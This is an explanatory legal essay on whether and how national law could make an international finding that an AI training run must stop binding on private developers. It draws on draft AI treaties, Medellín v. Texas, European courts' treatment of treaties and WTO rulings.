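# How national law could make an international finding that AI training must stop binding on private developers

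## What has to happen before an international finding binds a company

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), an international finding is a formal determination by an international body that an agreed condition now exists, for instance that an AI model has acquired a dangerous capability. No treaty in force yet provides for findings that would stop the training of a model, but researchers have drafted several treaties that would. Treaties create duties for states, however, and the most capable models mostly come from private companies, which train them in data centres they own or rent. Whether a finding would stop training therefore depends on whether national law, through a statute, regulation or court order, turns the state's duty into a duty of the company. Governments have faced the same problem with trade rulings, UN sanctions, narcotic drugs, ozone-depleting chemicals and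 aircraft safety, and have dealt with it in quite different ways.

Suppose a US company is 40 days into a 90-day training run for a large model. An international body, acting under a treaty the United States has ratified, finds that the model has crossed the capability trigger, the level of capability at which the parties agreed that training must stop. The company disputes the finding. Who can lawfully order the training stopped?

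A company's management can stop its training runs at any time, subject to its contracts. Anyone else needs legal authority. The international body has none over a private company on US soil unless US law grants it some. The President can use only the powers that the Constitution or an act of Congress grants. A federal judge can issue an injunction, but only if somebody with a right to sue shows that the company is breaking a rule that applies to it. All three depend on a rule of domestic law that makes it unlawful for the company to continue training. An order to stop binds the developer only if it rests on such a rule and a court would enforce it.

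### Duties of the state and duties of the company

Ratification makes the United States answerable to the other parties, but this places no legal duty on the company. If the run continues to day 90, the other parties can protest, start whatever dispute procedure the treaty contains, and perhaps retaliate. International law does not let the United States use a gap in its own statutes as an excuse.

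Countries differ in the domestic effect they give to ratified treaties. In a dualist system, a treaty binds persons only after domestic enactment. In the United Kingdom, the usual example, ministers can ratify a treaty, but changing anyone's legal duties takes legislation. In a monist system, which the Netherlands comes close to having, a treaty can bind persons once the state has ratified and published it. These labels are rough. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but US courts directly apply only self-executing provisions, which need no further act of Congress. Even in a monist system, ratification may not be enough to bind a company. A clause under which "each party shall prevent" dangerous training names no company, responsible agency or penalty, so a Dutch judge would find little in it to apply.

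How firmly an international body's act binds states is a separate question from whether it has legal force inside them. Under the UN Charter, members must carry out Security Council decisions, but most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, which states may lawfully decline to follow. Neither kind of act by itself puts a legal duty on a company in Texas, even when a decision binds the United States. A legislature can also give a recommendation the force of domestic law.

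The finding still needs an implementing measure, which is the statute, regulation or order that turns an international decision into a duty on persons within a country. If Congress had passed an act years before the run began that forbids anyone to keep training a model once the international body finds it over the trigger, the company's duty would begin on day 40. Such an act uses a dynamic reference, meaning that it adopts an outside list or standard as it changes over time. If the act had adopted only the findings that existed when it was enacted, it would not cover this model, and Congress or an agency would have to act again. A dynamic reference avoids that delay by letting an outside body fill in part of US law, which is a form of delegation and invites a constitutional challenge.

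Where no such act exists, the quickest remedy is an emergency order, which takes effect temporarily before the full hearing that would normally come first. An official might suspend the training run on day 41 and hear the company's evidence on day 60. The official would still need a statute that grants this power. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would let a regulator suspend a model.

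### What the draft agreements leave to national law

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic that a run performs) and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, under an Executive Council that includes both countries.

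The main limit is a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on the computation used in training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to reach the ceiling, so a run that reached it in 90 days would need roughly 130 chips, a tiny cluster by the standards of a leading developer. Under this limit a frontier run would normally never begin, so there would usually be no run for an international finding to stop.

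Capability matters again for the smaller, monitored runs. These could start only after US and Chinese inspectors at the facility had approved them in writing. If monitoring then indicates worrying capabilities or behaviour, Article IV lets the technical body "issue an order to pause a training run or class of training runs" until the body considers it safe to proceed, which is nearly the same as the day-40 finding.

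The pause clause does not specify who receives the order, but on the most natural reading it goes to the state. Each party promises in Article IV not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to exceed the thresholds, and in Article I to carry out the agreement's other measures. But Article IV does not expressly require a party to pass a law, appoint an authority to serve the order on the company, or punish a company that ignores it. The only express duty to enact statutes is in Article IX, and it concerns restricted research, such as work on more efficient training methods. There each party must create or empower a domestic agency and amend its statutes as necessary so that the agency can impose deterrent penalties. The promise to "ban and prohibit" oversized runs arguably implies a duty to legislate too, but the implication is weaker for a run that began lawfully, below the ceiling,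 and that the technical body later wants paused. A government that read its obligations narrowly could therefore penalize restricted research without creating any penalty for ignoring a pause order.

Under the draft, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so a pause order against a US company would stand only if the US government chose not to block it. The likelier difficulty under this draft is that a government wants to comply but lacks the power to. Where delay poses a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. In the hypothetical, a large enough cut to the threshold on day 40 would put the run over the limit, but without the Council's approval the cut would expire on day 70, with twenty days of training left. The articles contain no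 matching emergency procedure for national authorities.

The verification methods that Article VII permits include mechanisms on the chips themselves that would let the Executive Council disable them remotely if it could not verify compliance. The computers might then stop without an order from any US official. The company could still argue that nobody had the legal right to switch them off, and without an implementing measure it might well be correct.

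In their commentary, Scher and colleagues cite two cases in which the United States restricted private industry to meet earlier treaty commitments: the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, with the Commerce Department's regulations, and the amendment of the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol. The United States ratified the chemical weapons convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Act until October 1998. In those 18 months, a developer could complete six 90-day training runs one after another.

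*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviewed existing treaty ideas and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and periodically audit models above it during development. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states parties "should ensure its development is paused". The abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the recommendations leave ultimate responsibility for enforcement, including enforcement of pauses, with the states. This difference matters to a company because it determines whose order the company has to obey. The recommendations don't specify a national statute for the pause, a penalty for defying it or a way to appeal it.

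The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has one legal advantage. Scholefield and colleagues report the view that tests requiring deep access to a model may have to be run by the institute in the developer's own country, with the other institutes recognising its results. In the hypothetical, the finding might then come from a US agency, and Congress could more easily attach legal consequences to it than to a finding by a foreign or international body. A company could still challenge the evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK institute's own statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and Luca Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous. The company's lawyers would raise Righetti's argument at the start of any court challenge.

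Another proposal in the review, by Robert Trager and others, comes closer to addressing national enforcement. An international organisation would certify states that comply with international standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Governments would then have a commercial reason to pass the laws needed to meet the standards.

### Diplomacy in November 2026

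None of these drafts is under formal negotiation. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the first binding AI treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it gives no international body the power to stop a training run.

The United States has a voluntary accord with companies and a dialogue with China. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the accord is one page long. Each company is to keep internal controls and its own safety team, submit to independent audits or evaluations, and have a board committee follow up on the repair of any faults. The accord creates no enforceable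 federal requirements. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, such commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That might matter in a lawsuit after an accident, but it would not help an official on day 40. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation.

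The dialogue with China dates from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a few days earlier. The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official texts, which are almost identical, except that Beijing kept the word "AI". Neither mentions limits on training. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A joint finding about a model's capabilities would require at least that exchange.

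On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account of their meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later told CNBC of an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That understanding covers how the two governments use AI and does not restrict private training.

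Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their agreement in stages. Secure communication channels between US and Chinese officials come in the second stage, negotiations over training limits in the third, and a formal agreement in the fourth. By that measure, the treaty in the hypothetical is a long way off. National legislation need not wait for it, though, since Congress could pass an implementing law that takes effect only when the treaty enters into force.

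### Six questions for any implementing measure

To have its law ready before day 40, a legislature would have to settle the following points. Precedents from other fields differ on each one.

1. What sets the duty off? The finding may be enough, or it may only oblige a national official to consider the matter.
2. Who turns it into domestic law? It could be Congress, the President, an agency or a court. With a dynamic reference the legislature has done the work in advance.
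3. How long does that take? The company in the hypothetical needs only fifty more days.
4. How much discretion remains? An official who may refuse, narrow or postpone the halt can correct a bad finding. The same official can also protect a national champion, and the other parties to the treaty will have that in mind.
5. What is the penalty? A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run may treat a small fine as one more cost of finishing it.
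6. Who can review it? A court might examine the finding, or only the domestic order that rests on it. It might also suspend the order while it considers the case, and if that suspension lasts until day 90 the company will have its model whatever the court decides.

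## Medellín v. Texas: an international judgment without domestic force

On day 40, the US government might ask a federal judge to enforce the finding directly, arguing that the treaty behind it is already US law. The main precedent against this argument is the Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled against the United States in a dispute over death sentences, and the President wanted to comply, but the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to.

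### The arrest, the judgment and the execution

The United States ratified the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations in 1969. The convention requires police who detain a foreigner to tell him without delay that he may have his country's consulate informed. A separate treaty, the Optional Protocol, let one party sue another over the convention at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court in The Hague that decides disputes between states.

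José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since preschool, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in June 1993. He confessed within three hours of his arrest. The police gave him the usual warnings but did not tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. He first objected to this failure after his appeal had failed. The state courts held that he was too late under the rule of procedural default, which bars a defendant from raising an objection that he did not raise at the proper time.

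Mexico sued the United States over the cases of Medellín and other Mexicans on death row. In *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals (Mexico v. United States of America)* (2004), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached its obligations towards 51 of them. The United States had to review and reconsider their convictions and sentences "by means of its own choosing", regardless of state rules on late claims.

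In a memorandum of 28 February 2005, President George W. Bush declared that the United States would discharge its obligations under the judgment "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later his administration withdrew from the Optional Protocol. Medellín went back to the Texas courts with the judgment and the memorandum, and they again rejected his case. On 25 March 2008 the Supreme Court upheld their ruling by six votes to three.

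Mexico returned to the ICJ, which on 16 July ordered the United States to prevent the execution while the ICJ considered Mexico's further request. Texas had scheduled the execution for 5 August. That day the U.S. Supreme Court refused to postpone it, in a second decision also named *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The Court pointed out that in the four months since its March ruling, Congress had got no further than introducing a bill. Texas executed Medellín the same day.

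Mexico argued that the United States had breached the UN Charter by disregarding the July order. On 19 January 2009, in its *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004*, the ICJ ruled that the execution had breached the order. But it added that nothing in *Avena* required US courts to give the judgment direct effect. The United States had to achieve the result the judgment required, but its own law determined how.

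### The doctrine since Foster v. Neilson

In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court gave a strong reading to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which binds the judges of every state to treaties. Virginia had let its citizens discharge debts to British creditors by paying the state instead. The peace treaty of 1783 promised creditors that they would meet no legal obstacle to recovering their debts, and the Court enforced that promise against a Virginian debtor, although Congress had passed no act to implement it.

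*Foster v. Neilson* (1829) introduced the limit. In the treaty by which Spain ceded Florida, the United States had agreed that certain Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall held that a treaty provision is equivalent to an act of the legislature when it "operates of itself", but that here the United States had only promised that Congress would pass an act confirming the grants. A claimant under the grants therefore had nothing to enforce. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, lawyers showed the Court the equally authentic Spanish text, which confirmed the grants by force of the treaty itself, and the Court reversed its position.

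*Self-Execution and Treaty Duality* (Bradley 2009) traces the modern doctrine of self-execution to *Foster*. Judges often found provisions self-executing. In the early cases that *International Law at a Crossroads* surveys, the treaties created private rights to enforce contracts, own or inherit property, challenge detention or carry on a trade. A clause requiring a halt to AI training would create no such right. It would restrict what companies may do, and the natural plaintiff would be the government.

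### The majority's argument

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for five justices. His argument on the ICJ judgment has the following steps:

1. An international obligation becomes federal law only if Congress implements it by statute, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention that it be self-executing and the United States ratifies it on that basis.
2. Congress had passed no statute giving effect to judgments like *Avena*.
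3. The Optional Protocol only gave the ICJ jurisdiction. A state can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to carry out its decision.
4. The duty to comply comes from Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in its own cases. These words commit governments to future action through their political branches. They give no instruction to judges.
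5. Article 94(2) provides a single remedy for non-compliance, recourse to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If ICJ judgments bound US courts automatically, there would be nothing to veto.
6. The ICJ's Statute, which is annexed to the Charter, does not fill the gap. Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, and a judgment binds only the parties.
7. *Avena* was therefore not federal law, and Texas could apply its ordinary rule on late claims.

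The fourth step is weak by itself, since "undertakes" can mean "promises". The fifth is stronger, and Roberts thought it fatally undermined Medellín's case. When the Senate approved the Charter in 1945, senators knew that the United States could block enforcement, and it is hard to believe they meant to give the same decision to every state judge. Roberts also relied on other countries' practice. The Optional Protocol then had 47 parties, and neither Medellín nor his supporters could name one that treated ICJ judgments as binding in its courts.

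Lawyers still argue about how much the first step requires. Roberts wrote that a treaty need not contain "talismanic words" and that judges need only decide whether its terms reflect a decision by the President and the Senate to give it domestic effect. But elsewhere he expected parties who wanted that effect to have stated it clearly. Geslison (2009) reads the decision as creating a presumption that treaties are not self-executing, and reports the complaint that the majority departed from the Constitution's original meaning while professing to follow it.

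Roberts also worried that if an ICJ judgment were automatically domestic law, no US court could question its reasoning. In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), the justices had already rejected the ICJ's reading of the same convention for prisoners whom *Avena* did not name. The worry applies with more force to a self-executing AI finding, because a developer would want to challenge the evaluation of its model and, on Roberts's reasoning, might have no US court in which to do so.

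### Why the President could not fill the gap

The Bush administration agreed that the judgment did not bind Texas automatically. It argued that the President could make it binding. To test this claim, the U.S. Supreme Court used the framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which it had struck down President Truman's seizure of privately owned steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson, in a concurring opinion, had sorted presidential acts into three categories:

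- With express or implied authorization from Congress, the President's power is at its greatest.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the President relies on his own constitutional powers, and long acquiescence by Congress can help him.
- Against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

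The administration claimed the first category, arguing that treaties that oblige the United States to comply implicitly authorize the President to ensure compliance. Roberts put the memorandum in the third. The Senate had consented to these treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect of their own, so a President who gave them that effect on his own was acting against the Senate's understanding. Under the Constitution, turning a treaty obligation into domestic law requires the legislature, either through a self-executing treaty that the President makes with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or through a statute passed by both houses of Congress.

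Once ratified, a non-self-executing AI treaty would oblige the United States to stop the run, but a President who relied on the treaty alone to order the company to stop would fall into Jackson's weakest category. He might argue that *Medellín* is different because the memorandum told state courts to reopen final criminal judgments, an intrusion on the states that troubled Roberts. A halt would not intrude on the states. But Truman's seizure of the steel mills did not intrude on them either, and the Supreme Court still ruled against him.

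The administration also relied on the President's power to settle claims between Americans and foreign governments by executive agreement. Roberts accepted that power, which rests on two centuries of practice that Congress knew about and tolerated, but found no similar history of presidents giving orders to state courts. Nor is there a history of presidents ordering a halt to private research under a treaty. Roberts rejected the argument from the President's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" because the judgment was not domestic law.

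The majority left the President other lawful means of compliance, and earlier ICJ cases show two of them. After the ICJ fixed the maritime boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine in 1984, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration issued a rule that complied with the judgment. An agency with suitable statutory powers over AI could likewise issue a rule to comply with a finding that training must stop. In 1998, when the ICJ asked the United States to prevent the execution of Ángel Breard, a Paraguayan, the Secretary of State wrote to the governor of Virginia to request a delay. The government told the Supreme Court that it could use persuasion but not legal compulsion, and Virginia executed Breard.

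### Stevens, Breyer and the later critics

Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority but rejected any presumption against self-execution. He compared Article 94's phrase "undertakes to comply" with clearer wording in two other treaties. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, decisions of its Seabed Disputes Chamber are enforceable in each party's territory like orders of that party's highest court. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, governments undertake to adopt "legislative, technical and administrative measures", which plainly points to a later statute. Article 94 lies between the two, and Stevens thought its best reading left compliance to the political branches. He urged Texas to comply anyway, since a hearing would burden it little and the nation's honour was at stake.

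Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that no sensible drafter would include the clause on self-execution that the majority was looking for. British treaties nearly always need an act of Parliament to take effect in domestic law, while Dutch law incorporates many treaties directly, so negotiators from the two countries have no reason to agree on a clause that would mean something different in each. Breyer listed 29 Supreme Court decisions that had treated treaty provisions as self-executing and found only two, including *Foster*, that had not. Roberts replied that lower courts had regularly found treaties non-self-executing. Breyer also noted that the Spanish text of Article 94, "compromete a cumplir", expresses a present obligation, and recalled that a Spanish text had changed the result in *Percheman*. He argued that the veto protected a government that had decided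 not to comply, whereas this President had decided to comply.

Instead of a textual test, Breyer would ask whether a provision deals with matters that judges ordinarily handle, whether it sets definite standards, and whether enforcing it would require a new kind of lawsuit or cause conflict with Congress or the President. *Avena* easily met this test because it called for a hearing on whether a procedural error had harmed a defendant. Breyer named military hostilities and the handling of nuclear material as subjects on which Congress would probably not want automatic enforcement, and an order to stop training a dangerous AI model resembles those more than it does an inheritance dispute. A halt clause might therefore fail before the dissenters as well as the majority, unless it set a standard precise enough for a judge to apply.

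Scholars have criticized the decision on several grounds. Quigley, in *A tragi-comedy of errors erodes self-execution of treaties*, argues that the case should have been decided on the question of presidential power. Sloss (2012) objects that the concept of self-execution conflates two questions: what a treaty obliges the United States to do, which is a matter of treaty interpretation, and which branch has the authority to carry it out, which is a matter of US constitutional and statutory law. In his view, the treaty-makers' intention that judges look for on the second question is usually fictitious. Ramsey (2015) denies that US treaty-makers can make a treaty unenforceable merely by intending it, because under the Constitution judges "shall be bound" by treaties.

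The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, took a more accommodating approach in its Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, adopted in 2018. Under its rules on self-execution, which build on *Medellín*, courts should ask what the US treaty-makers understood and consider whether the provision is precise and obligatory enough for judges to apply, with no general presumption for or against self-execution. Schaefer (2024), in *Self-Executing International Agreements and Private Rights of Action*, welcomes these rules but wants courts to consider also whether the agreement has its own international enforcement mechanism and whether other countries give the provision direct effect. Lower courts remain bound by *Medellín*. Peters (2022), in *The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law*, points out that the institute cannot make law and that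 its restatements carry only as much weight as courts and governments choose to give them.

### Could treaty wording make a halt self-executing?

A treaty could probably make the prohibition itself binding in domestic law. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in Medellín expressly left open the possibility that a treaty could give an international tribunal's judgments domestic force. Drafters could adapt the Law of the Sea wording and provide that the technical body's pause order "shall be enforceable in the territory of each party in the same manner as an order of its highest court". They should also provide that no person may continue a training run after receiving such an order, so that a judge could see whose conduct is unlawful and from when. Whether the Constitution allows an outside body this much power over Americans is a separate question of delegation.

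The Senate would then have to accept the clause. It can attach a declaration that a treaty is not self-executing, as it did to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and since 2008 the executive branch and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee have usually specified whether a treaty needs legislation. Congress has sometimes passed a statute even when a treaty's wording was firm. The main convention on investment arbitration requires parties to enforce an award's financial terms as if the award were a final judgment of their own courts, and Congress still passed an act to that effect. That act covers only money, and US courts do not generally enforce foreign judgments that order a party to do or stop doing something, as an order to halt training would.

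Someone must also have the right to sue to enforce the halt. The majority in *Medellín* noted that courts presume that even self-executing treaties do not let private parties sue, so a rival developer or a worried citizen probably could not. The federal government probably could, because in *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925), which Breyer cited, the Supreme Court recognised that the executive can go to court to carry out treaty obligations without a specific statute.

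Criminal penalties would still need an act of Congress. Since *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), federal courts have refused to punish conduct that Congress has not made a crime, and lower courts and commentators have long applied the same principle to treaties. The President and the Senate make treaties, so a crime created by treaty alone would bypass the House of Representatives. Without a statute, the government would rely mainly on an injunction. A company that defied one would risk punishment for contempt of court, which can include heavy fines and, for responsible executives, jail. But that risk would begin only when the judge issued the order, and the company would face no criminal charge for training it did between the finding and the injunction.

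The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues falls well short of this standard. Article IV addresses governments, and the duty in Article IX to amend statutes resembles the wording in a plant-protection treaty that Stevens took to rule out self-execution. The US veto on the Executive Council is a weaker objection to automatic enforcement than the US veto under the UN Charter. The Charter veto applies to the enforcement of a judgment that already exists, so automatic enforcement would make it pointless. Under the AI draft, the United States could veto the pause order itself. If it let the order stand, automatic enforcement would be consistent with that choice, and a better-drafted clause could state this.

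### Dutch, British and German courts

The Netherlands comes closest to giving an international finding immediate force. Under Article 93 of its constitution, provisions of treaties "and of resolutions by international institutions" become binding once published if their content can bind everyone. Article 94 bars the application of Dutch statutes that conflict with such provisions. The inclusion of resolutions matters for AI because a finding made years after ratification could bind a Dutch company even though it appeared nowhere in the treaty that parliament approved.

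Dutch judges still have to decide whether a provision is precise enough to apply. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a clause of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention was precise enough, even though the clause addressed governments, and struck down an exemption that had let small cafés permit smoking. That ruling only removed an exception to an existing smoking ban. To halt a training run where no Dutch law restricts training, a court would have to derive the whole prohibition from the finding, and the finding would need to be addressed to developers. Even then, a fine or prison sentence would require a statute, because Article 16 of the constitution allows punishment only under an earlier law.

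In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a treaty creates no rights in domestic law unless Parliament enacts it. When the International Tin Council, an organisation that states had created by treaty to support the price of tin, defaulted on its debts in 1985, its creditors sued the member governments. The House of Lords applied this dualist rule in *J.H. Rayner v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1989) and held that the creditors could not enforce the treaty because Parliament had not enacted it. The UK Supreme Court relied on the same rule in *Miller* (2017), when it held that ministers needed an act of Parliament to give notice of withdrawal from the European Union.

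A British minister who wanted to enforce an international finding on day 40 would therefore need either an existing statutory power or a new act. Parliament can pass an act in a single day, as it did on 12 April 2025 with a law that let ministers direct steel companies to keep their plants running. A government with a firm majority could get a law to halt AI training passed as quickly.

German law falls between these approaches. In September 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court considered complaints by foreign prisoners whom German police had not told of their consular rights. Germany's highest criminal court had read the Vienna Convention narrowly. The Constitutional Court sent the cases back, holding that German courts must take the ICJ's interpretation of the convention into account, including its reasoning in *Avena*, a case to which Germany was not a party. Three months earlier, in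 *Sanchez-Llamas*, the US Supreme Court had given the same interpretation "respectful consideration" but declined to follow it.

The German duty helps only where a domestic rule already exists for courts to interpret. Parliament had approved the Vienna Convention, and the court hearing the prisoners' cases had to apply it. If a German statute banned the training of "dangerous" models, an international finding could weigh heavily in a court's decision about whether a particular model was dangerous, but the finding could not create the ban itself. Courts that give effect to international law in one field can also refuse to do so in another. EU courts, for example, deny direct effect to World Trade Organization rulings.

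### The finding on day 40

If the treaty in the hypothetical used the language of the current drafts, a US judge would very probably refuse to enforce the finding, because it would bind only the United States and not private developers. An international body would also make the finding after the treaty was ratified, and even before *Medellín*, a federal appeals court doubted in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that such decisions could bind domestically without action by Congress.

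The President could order the halt anyway. If the treaty were his only authority, the company would probably win in court, though perhaps not soon. Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, but higher courts suspended that ruling, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court's decision on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. An unlawful halt of the same length would run from day 40 to day 95. The company could then resume the remaining fifty days of training, so the order would only delay the model. A court would be at least as likely to suspend the President's order within days.

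The President could also ask developers to stop. Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another prisoner named in *Avena*, 43 days after the ICJ's judgment, partly because the State Department had urged him to consider the treaty. A developer might respond to a similar appeal, especially if it feared what Congress would do next. But Texas, despite the same judgment and a formal presidential memorandum, refused to comply for more than four years.

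Congress can do better by legislating in advance. Stevens suggested making ICJ judgments enforceable after a waiting period in which the political branches could intervene, and cited a law under which international fishery agreements take effect after 120 days. The political branches would keep the choice that Roberts wanted to protect, but a President's inaction would no longer block compliance. A 120-day wait is far too long for an AI finding, because the training run would finish 70 days before the halt began unless the statute also required the company to suspend training during the wait.

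## WTO rulings in EU and US courts

The World Trade Organization (WTO) already has a standing procedure, like the one the draft AI treaties propose, for finding that a government must change course by a deadline. A panel of trade experts hears one government's complaint against another. The member governments, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, then adopt the panel's report unless every one of them objects. An Appellate Body heard appeals until it lost its quorum in December 2019. The losing government gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply. If it misses that deadline, it must negotiate compensation on request. If the two sides don't agree within 20 days, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs.

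Private firms have often tried to use WTO rulings in court. In EU law, they can do so only if the rule they rely on has direct effect, which means private parties can invoke it in court to claim a right or to have an EU regulation struck down. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, grants direct effect to many treaties, but it has refused it to world trade law since 1972, even where the WTO had ruled against the EU and the deadline for complying had passed.

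### Why the Court treats trade law differently

*International Fruit Company* (1972) began when Dutch authorities refused several importers licences for apples from outside the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The importers argued that the Community's restrictions breached the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), on which the WTO was later built. The European Court of Justice accepted that GATT bound the Community but held that the importers could not rely on it, because its rules were too flexible. Governments could suspend their obligations when imports hurt domestic producers, and they settled disputes mainly by consultation. In *Kupferberg* (1982), by contrast, the Court let an importer of Portuguese wine rely on a free-trade agreement between the Community and Portugal, which had not yet joined.

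The WTO's stricter dispute procedure, in force from 1995, weakened the argument from flexibility. Portugal, by then a member state, tried to have the case law changed. It had voted against a Council decision approving textile deals with India and Pakistan, and it asked the European Court of Justice to annul the decision for breaching WTO rules. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), the court refused to review the decision under WTO law.

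The judges began with the principle that the parties to an agreement may decide what effect it will have in their own courts, and that judges have to settle the question only if the agreement does not. Any treaty drafter can use this principle. The WTO agreements do not settle the question, so the judges looked at the agreements' nature and purpose, giving most attention to the room they leave for negotiation. A government that misses its deadline to comply must negotiate compensation, which lets it keep the offending law for a time in exchange for concessions elsewhere. Governments would lose that option if judges had to set aside every law that conflicted with WTO rules.

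The Court also considered reciprocity, because some of the EU's most important trading partners did not let their courts test domestic law against WTO rules. In *Kupferberg*, it had held that such a difference between two parties' courts is not by itself a lack of reciprocity, but it limited that point to agreements that create special ties or deliberately unequal obligations. The WTO agreements, by contrast, rest on "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements". If only European judges enforced them, the EU's legislature and executive would lose the "scope for manoeuvre" that their counterparts abroad kept.

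### Bananas, batteries and spectacle cases

Unlike Portugal, the French meat trader Biret had a WTO ruling to point to. It blamed its losses on the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones, which the WTO had ruled against in February 1998. According to the advocate general, who advises the European Court of Justice before it decides, the EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply, and Biret sued for damages on 28 June 2000. He thought a firm should be able to rely on a ruling once the deadline had passed. In *Biret International SA v Council of the European Union* (2003), the court held that judicial review of the period before the deadline would make it pointless to give the EU time to comply. It did not have to decide about the period after the deadline, because Biret had gone into liquidation in 1995 and could show no loss in that period.

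From 1993 the EU's import scheme favoured bananas from African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The WTO found the scheme discriminatory in 1997 and gave the EU until 1 January 1999 to change it. The EU adopted a revised scheme in 1998, but the WTO found that it also broke the rules.

Léon Van Parys, a Belgian firm, imported bananas from Ecuador, which was not among the favoured states. In 1998 and 1999, the Belgian authorities refused to license the full quantities it had applied for, according to the International Law Group's *World Trade Organization*. EU rules for the first quarter of 1999 allowed importers only 70.8% of the Ecuadorean bananas they requested. Van Parys argued that WTO law entitled it to the licences. The Belgian authorities replied that granting them would have breached the EU's quotas, according to The Lawyer's *Vlaemminck makes failed appeal on behalf of fruit seller*.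 Belgium's highest administrative court asked the European Court of Justice whether the EU regulations were valid.

In *Léon Van Parys NV v Belgisch Interventie- en Restitutiebureau (BIRB)* (2005), the European Court of Justice held that Van Parys could not rely on a WTO ruling to have EU quotas disapplied, even though the deadline for compliance had passed and the EU had promised to comply. The court found the promise too general to be a particular obligation that a court could enforce. It also reasoned that the WTO dispute system gives considerable weight to negotiation even after a ruling, and that disapplying the quotas would deprive the EU of the chance to reach a settlement.

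When the EU failed to comply with a WTO ruling against its banana import rules, the WTO authorized the United States to retaliate against up to $191.4 million of EU exports a year. The United States chose the products, including industrial batteries and spectacle cases, and put a 100% duty on them until the two sides settled in 2001. Two Italian manufacturers with no connection to the banana dispute sought compensation from the EU. FIAMM, which made industrial batteries, claimed €10.8 million, and Fedon, which made spectacle cases, claimed €2.3 million, according to Alemanno (2008), in *European Court rejects damages claim from innocent bystanders*.

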